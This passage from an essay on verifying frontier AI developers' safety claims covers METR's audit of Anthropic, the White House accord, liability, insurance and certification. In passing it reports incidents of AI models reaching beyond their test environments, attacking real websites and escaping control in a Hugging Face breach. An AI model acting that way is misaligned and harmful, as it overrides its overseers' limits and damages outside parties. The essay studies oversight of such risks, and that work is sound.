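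METR had to take some things on trust too, since it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It could have caught an inconsistency between two sets of internal figures, but it might have missed a careful forgery. Nothing suggests that Anthropic forged anything, and the company had no simple motive to push the estimate in one direction. A high estimate supported Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down and might have impressed investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares, while a low one would have made its models look safer.

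On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full assessment or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

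Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors send full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator, and Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee could keep commercial secrets. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, could instead read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions. This would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat and reveal almost nothing to Anthropic's rivals.

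### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, citing friendship, money, staff and power.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes the disclosure understates the problem, and that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's essay does not document particular relationships, but METR's disclosure is enough to raise the concern. People find it harder to accuse a friend than a stranger of carelessness, and the auditing experiments found some bias even where no friendship was involved.

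METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits this can't be proved.

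METR names many of its donors, who include large foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. This rule doesn't exclude a foundation whose donors own shares in a developer, so Gyges has found a gap. But METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a single $10 million grant is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

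METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR spent about 28 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) on one question about one company. More money will let it hire, though it will have to compete with developers for the same people. For now, it can examine a few important claims closely but can't watch everything Anthropic does.

Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and this may be the most serious problem, though Gyges gives it the least weight. Anthropic likens the METR team, which it invited, to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't remove those examiners, because they work for the government and the law requires their presence.

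Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those that hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part. The operational part is harder, because METR can do its most valuable work only with Anthropic's permission. Withdrawing that permission would harm Anthropic, since people would notice if METR left soon after a critical report. Anthropic could more easily narrow METR's access a little at each renewal.

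METR's conduct so far suggests that it does not simply write what its hosts want. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, suggested that a warning threshold might already have been crossed, and told the public how much Anthropic redacted. But in both of its reviews of automated research, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It has not yet had to tell the company that a profitable model posed an unacceptable risk, which would be a much harder test of the relationship.

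A law could let outside evaluators work without an invitation from the developer. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have already committed to using external evaluators, with some exemptions.

### The White House accord

The American government has chosen a voluntary approach for now. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

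The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX represents Elon Musk's AI business on the December list.

| Layer | Its task | What the companies promised in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | A plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
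| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

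This structure is sensible. It resembles the three lines of defense that large companies use to manage risk, with an outside auditor added, and it gives the board a source of information besides the managers who want to release a model. The mention of hacking also shows that the signatories had learned from the incidents disclosed that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that models had reached beyond their test environments.

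The accord does not specify who counts as an external auditor. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a nonprofit such as METR, an accounting firm with no experience of AI, or a consultancy that earns far more from the developer in other ways. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But the evaluators in those agreements have agreed to examine specific things, such as one training run or one set of tests, and none of them is responsible for assessing whether OpenAI's controls work as a whole.

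The accord also gives the auditor little to measure against. The companies have promised to meet regularly and develop common standards, but each has until the end of January to put its own minimum standards in place. An auditor hired on December 31 could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The companies have set no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit.

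The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it does mention that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

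If an auditor finds problems, the board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes them. But the accord sets no deadline for the fixes and no penalty for failing to make them, and it does not require the company to show the auditor's report to the government or the public. A developer could receive a damning report, keep it private, and release the model the same week, before fixing the problems.

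## Would liability or compulsory insurance make safety claims more accurate?

Under the White House accord, a developer faces no penalty for declaring a dangerous model safe. Liability can change that by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. A developer that underestimates a risk then loses money, so it has a reason to find out how large the risk is, even when nobody is checking its work.

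### What an accurate answer is worth to the developer

Suppose a developer could release a model today with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, or remove the danger by delaying the release, which would cost it $100 million. The expected harm is $200 million (0.001 × $200 billion), so a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would wait.

But courts can't collect money that a developer doesn't have. If they could collect only $20 billion, the developer's expected bill would be $20 million, and its expected gain from releasing the model would be $80 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because any part of a judgment beyond what it owns costs it nothing.

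| What courts can collect | Expected bill at a 0.1% chance of disaster | Chance of disaster above which the developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 million | 0.05% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.5% |
| $300 million | $300,000 | 33% |

A start-up with $300 million would gain by releasing the model unless the chance of disaster was about one in three.

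The same limit makes accurate testing less valuable to a developer. Suppose one such model in ten has a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster and the other nine have none. Without a test, a developer facing full liability would delay all ten, at $100 million each. With a perfect test, it would delay only the dangerous one, at an average cost of $10 million per model, so it would pay up to $90 million per model for the test. Without a test, a developer that can lose only $20 billion would release all ten and expect to lose an average of $20 million per model. The test would reduce that to $10 million, so the developer would pay at most $10 million per model for it.

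The effect of liability also depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. If wishful thinking led it to put the chance of disaster at 0.01 per cent, it would expect to pay only $20 million even under full liability, and would release the model. The students in the lawsuit experiment misjudged their case even though they lost money by doing so.

A developer can benefit from knowing about a risk without disclosing it, so liability could lead AI developers to test more thoroughly but write less down. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, and a worried tester's memo would be useful evidence against the developer. Companies that suffer data breaches already face this problem. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential, and sometimes tell investigators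 not to write a report.

### Three ways to make a developer pay

A developer in California could have to pay if its model hurts someone, or if the developer makes a false statement about safety or breaks its own published framework.

| Reason for paying | Who can sue | How much | Ways to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people or property | Whoever suffered it | Damages, up to what the developer can pay | Prevent the harm, or make it hard to trace |
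| False statement about catastrophic risk, under SB 53 | Attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | Be accurate, or say less |
| Breaking its published framework, under SB 53 | Attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | Keep the promises, or make fewer |

In the United States, liability for harm usually requires negligence. As Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), injured people must identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building or releasing the model, that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. This will often be hard to prove, particularly when even the developer can't explain why its model misbehaved.

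Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and he thinks they could extend it to AI systems that nobody can predict or control. This matters for safety claims because a developer could no longer protect itself by showing that it followed accepted procedures, as it can under negligence. The procedures would help it only by preventing harm.

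In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued for a smaller role for liability, with lawsuits mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

### Chatbot cases and the new European rules

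The best-known American lawsuits over chatbots concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her argue that the chatbot was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

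The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model before a Google announcement. OpenAI denies responsibility and has blamed misuse of its product. If the case goes to trial, a jury may have to examine how OpenAI decided that the model was ready.

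Such cases are easier to prove than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, because there is a stored conversation. If an attacker used a stolen copy of a model to help design a weapon, the developer might have no record of it, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some compensation claims easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People seeking compensation for a death or injury in the family, damage to private property or lost data do not have to prove that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also ease the burden of proof when the technology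 makes a claim excessively difficult to prove.

Under the Directive, a company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. It depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that would have found the problem. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company.

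### Punitive damages for near misses

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil would make developers pay for the risk of some disasters that did not happen. His original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes doing this through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a model caused harm small enough for its developer to pay for, and the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add the expected cost of that catastrophe to the damages.

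In the example above, the expected harm is $200 million, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million, so it ignores the other $180 million. Suppose the same practices also have a 5 per cent chance of causing a near miss that ends up in court. Punitive damages of $3.6 billion for the near miss would add the missing $180 million to the developer's expected costs (0.05 × $3.6 billion), and the developer could afford them.

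If the chance of a near miss were only 0.5 per cent, the damages would have to be $36 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the discussion below his summary, Weil accepts that it wouldn't work very well if developers expect few warnings before a disaster.

He also acknowledges that a developer might try to eliminate the warnings without reducing the danger. He would therefore base the damages on how well precautions against the small harm would also prevent the large one. Keeping models off the internet during testing would probably prevent both harms, whereas training a model not to attack companies that are likely to sue would only prevent the lawsuit.

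A court would have to estimate how close a near miss came to a catastrophe, and experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. American law would also have to change. Weil notes that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that courts have no precedent for calculating them from harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a victim lost $10 million, damages of $3.6 billion would be 360 times that amount.

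My main doubt about the proposal would be its effect on disclosure.

Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on real websites by searching old records. If each discovery could cost the company billions, its lawyers might advise against searching again. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one that lets American pilots report mistakes confidentially. That would help others learn from near misses, though greater confidentiality would make the reports less useful to victims.

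### Fines for false statements and broken promises

California's SB 53 allows penalties before anyone is hurt, but legislators weakened those penalties before passing it. They cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the final law also left out liability provisions after industry lobbying.

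If a developer saved $100 million by skipping a promised delay, the fines would exceed the saving only after more than 100 violations. New York's fines will be slightly higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The good-faith exemption covers only statements that were also reasonable, so a developer that sincerely believed a badly supported claim could still be liable. This is useful because much of the error in safety determinations probably comes from biased but sincere judgment.

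A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their assessments. But a company that volunteers a long, candid risk report gives the attorney general more statements to challenge than one that publishes the minimum.

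SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, the Hugging Face breach. According to the text in AGORA, the law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing the broader bill that came before SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

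In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law again, this time by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

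Small fines make more sense if the law is mainly meant to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and government checking their claims. In November, Newsom proposed going further, with baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A shutdown could cost a developer far more than $1 million.

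### What liability did to credit ratings

Congress tried to make credit rating agencies more accurate by exposing them to lawsuits. Agencies had usually defended their ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 let a lawsuit go ahead if investors plausibly alleged that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission to punish agencies.

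*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. Holding other factors constant, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act, which would raise a 30 per cent share of junk ratings to about 34 per cent. The odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

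Investors also reacted less to bad news from the agencies. A downgrade cut a bond's price by an average of 1.02 per cent before the Act and 0.65 per cent afterwards. The company's share price fell by about half as much as it had before the Act.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency can expect a lawsuit if a bond it rated highly defaults, but nobody sues when a bond it rated as junk pays out in full. The agency can therefore protect itself by lowering ratings whatever its analysts think, so investors learn less from a low rating. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more valuable reputations to protect.

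*The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018), a longer study covering 6,594 rating changes between 2003 and 2014, complicates this result. Downgrades of non-financial companies became more informative after the Act, cutting bond prices by 1.10 per cent, compared with 0.70 per cent before the financial crisis. For banks and other financial companies, which are harder to rate, the effect fell from 0.45 to 0.24 per cent.

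The two studies disagree about non-financial bonds, possibly because they used different baseline periods. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis years, when prices reacted most strongly to downgrades, so the reaction would probably have weakened somewhat anyway. They controlled for economic conditions, but that may not have removed the whole effect. The evidence that liability made ratings more cautious is therefore better than the evidence that it made them less informative.

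Caution also had drawbacks. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that agencies waited for more good financial results before raising a rating.

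It is also unclear how much liability the agencies really faced. Guo, in *Credit Rating Agency Reform*, concludes that the rule that made lawsuits easier had little effect, and Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, writes that two attempts to expand liability were "almost immediately neutered". One would have made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new bond. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for bonds backed by loans froze, and the Commission suspended the requirement to include ratings for those bonds.

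AI evaluators could react the same way. A nonprofit such as METR could not pay for even a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so if it became liable for one, it might refuse to publish conclusions or call every model risky. Developers are less likely to become too cautious, because a developer that rates its own model as dangerous has to pay for stronger protections or delay a sale, whereas a rating agency loses much less when it gives somebody else's bond a lower rating. Some extra caution about catastrophes might be welcome, but if developers classed every new model as High to be safe, nobody could use the label to tell which models were dangerous.

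### Compulsory insurance

In his essay on AI developers and their referees, Weil proposes that the law require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance. This would shift part of the risk to an insurer, which can better afford it and has no model to sell. The developer would remain liable and would still bear part of each loss. Weil argues that an insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the customer if it overestimated it.

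The insurer could hire the same specialists as a private verifier and base its premiums on a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, and how widely it is available. It would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so a developer could save money by letting evaluators see more. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a publicly downloadable model, would trigger a new assessment.

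Weil thinks the government could run compulsory insurance without AI expertise, since it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. That seems too optimistic, because officials would need some idea of how much harm a developer's models could do to decide whether it needs $1 billion of cover or $100 billion.

An insurer has more reason to check a safety claim carefully when it sells more cover. Suppose it sells $300 million of cover against the disaster in the earlier example. The true risk is 0.1 per cent, so it should charge $300,000. If it wrongly put the risk at 0.01 per cent, it would charge $30,000 and lose $270,000 on average. It would have no reason to spend more than that on estimating the risk correctly, and METR used about $400,000 of computing credits on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach alone. With $20 billion of cover, the insurer would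 lose $18 million on average from the same mistake, which would pay for a serious investigation.

An insurer that underestimated the risk of disaster would probably not discover its mistake for a long time. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 per cent a year, the insurer would have a 99 per cent chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim (0.999^10). A developer could look for an insurer that underestimated the risk, much as a bond issuer looks for a generous credit rating.

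Weil concedes much of this. He writes that insurers, too, would be unable to pay the damages from the most extreme catastrophes, so premiums would hardly reflect those risks. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and keep government oversight of the dangers that premiums don't cover. He also points out that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, mostly reduce catastrophic risk as well. That is plausible for an escape like the one in July, but less so for help with biological weapons, where a model might not cause any smaller losses before a catastrophe.

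### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make people careless because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections, policy conditions and prices reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "net regulatory effect" and examines when it occurs. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

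Some examples from other industries are encouraging. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and buildings they insured were burning down. American car insurers fund crash tests, and the nuclear operators' mutual insurer uses inspection grades to set premiums. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that once an insurer has sold a policy, it profits from any reduction in risk, such as from safety training for drivers.

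Insurance for company directors is a less encouraging precedent. It pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, so insurers have good reason to discourage fraud. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the business and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. Managers did not want supervision, and an insurer that demanded changes risked losing them to a competitor. Insurers tried to charge riskier companies more, but Baker and Griffith doubted that this deterred much misconduct.

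Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are also sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. Trout cites their examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. The confidential investigations of data breaches are a similar problem. CSIS says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, but also credits cyber insurers with setting the standards that companies followed in practice. These claims can both be true if companies filled in the insurers' questionnaires and nobody checked the answers.

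Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the policyholder, which fits frontier AI. But he expects little from a general requirement to buy insurance. He would instead create one specialised insurer to cover only catastrophic risks for the few largest developers, preferably as a mutual they own together. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer it owns alone, since the same company would then both judge and bear the risk.

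If there were only one insurer, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want to know how careful they were. But AI developers would be more reluctant than nuclear operators to show competitors their work.

### Insurers are pulling back

Insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to reporting cited by CSIS. Insurers including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought such limits, and Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

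Most of these exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and an approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to. Still, the exclusions suggest that insurers would be reluctant to cover the developers, whose possible losses are much larger. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

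Insurers' main difficulty is that they can't see what their customers are doing with AI or whether the promised safeguards exist. In *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup*, would-be founders of an AI insurance company thought frontier developers would be poor customers, because these developers were large enough to do without outside insurance and knew far more about the risk than an insurer could.

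CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations so that insurers have evaluations they can rely on. Weil wants insurers to take over the verifiers' role. An insurer would need reliable evaluations before it could set a sensible price, so compulsory insurance can't replace external verification. But it could change who commissions the evaluation, from the developer to an insurer with a reason to want accurate results.

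Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, without waiting for a history of losses. But insuring reactors required help from Congress. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy a limited amount of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion.

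Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI. If five developers each had $20 billion that courts could collect, victims could recover up to $100 billion. The developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its $20 billion, so its incentive would hardly change. But its four rivals could each lose $20 billion too, which would give them a strong reason to demand better precautions.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover uninsurable AI disasters and charge each developer according to its risk. Officials would then have to judge that risk, which Weil hopes to spare them from doing. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. Trading these bonds would at least produce a public price for the risk, though buyers would need good information to set it.

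### Legal shields for certified developers

Some lawmakers have offered to reduce developers' liability in return for certification. Under the version of California's SB 813 that Weil criticised in July 2026, a developer could gain protection from lawsuits by meeting an accredited private body's standards. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers only partial protection.

The argument for a liability shield is that developers need a reason to volunteer for certification. Careful developers could also use a certificate to learn what the law requires, which is hard to know when "reasonable care" has no settled meaning for AI.

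But a liability shield weakens the developer's reason to do anything the certifier has not asked for. Suppose a further precaution would cost $6 million and cut the developer's expected legal bill from $20 million to $10 million. A fully liable developer would take it. If a certificate halved what the developer had to pay, the precaution would save only $5 million, less than it cost, and with a complete shield it would save nothing.

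Reducing liability for certified developers does the most damage when the certifier is lenient, because the developer then avoids both a strict inspection and paying for its mistakes. Developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, so lawmakers would be giving up some liability in exchange for a check that may be weak. Even Fathom, which backed SB 813, argues in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that rules about who is responsible for harm give any system of oversight "its teeth".

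A court could instead treat the certificate as one piece of evidence that the developer took care, and let victims show that the certifier missed something or that the developer hid it. Lawmakers could also protect certified developers only from punitive damages, and still require them to compensate the people they harmed. Either approach would give developers less reason to volunteer for verification, but that would not matter if the law required it.
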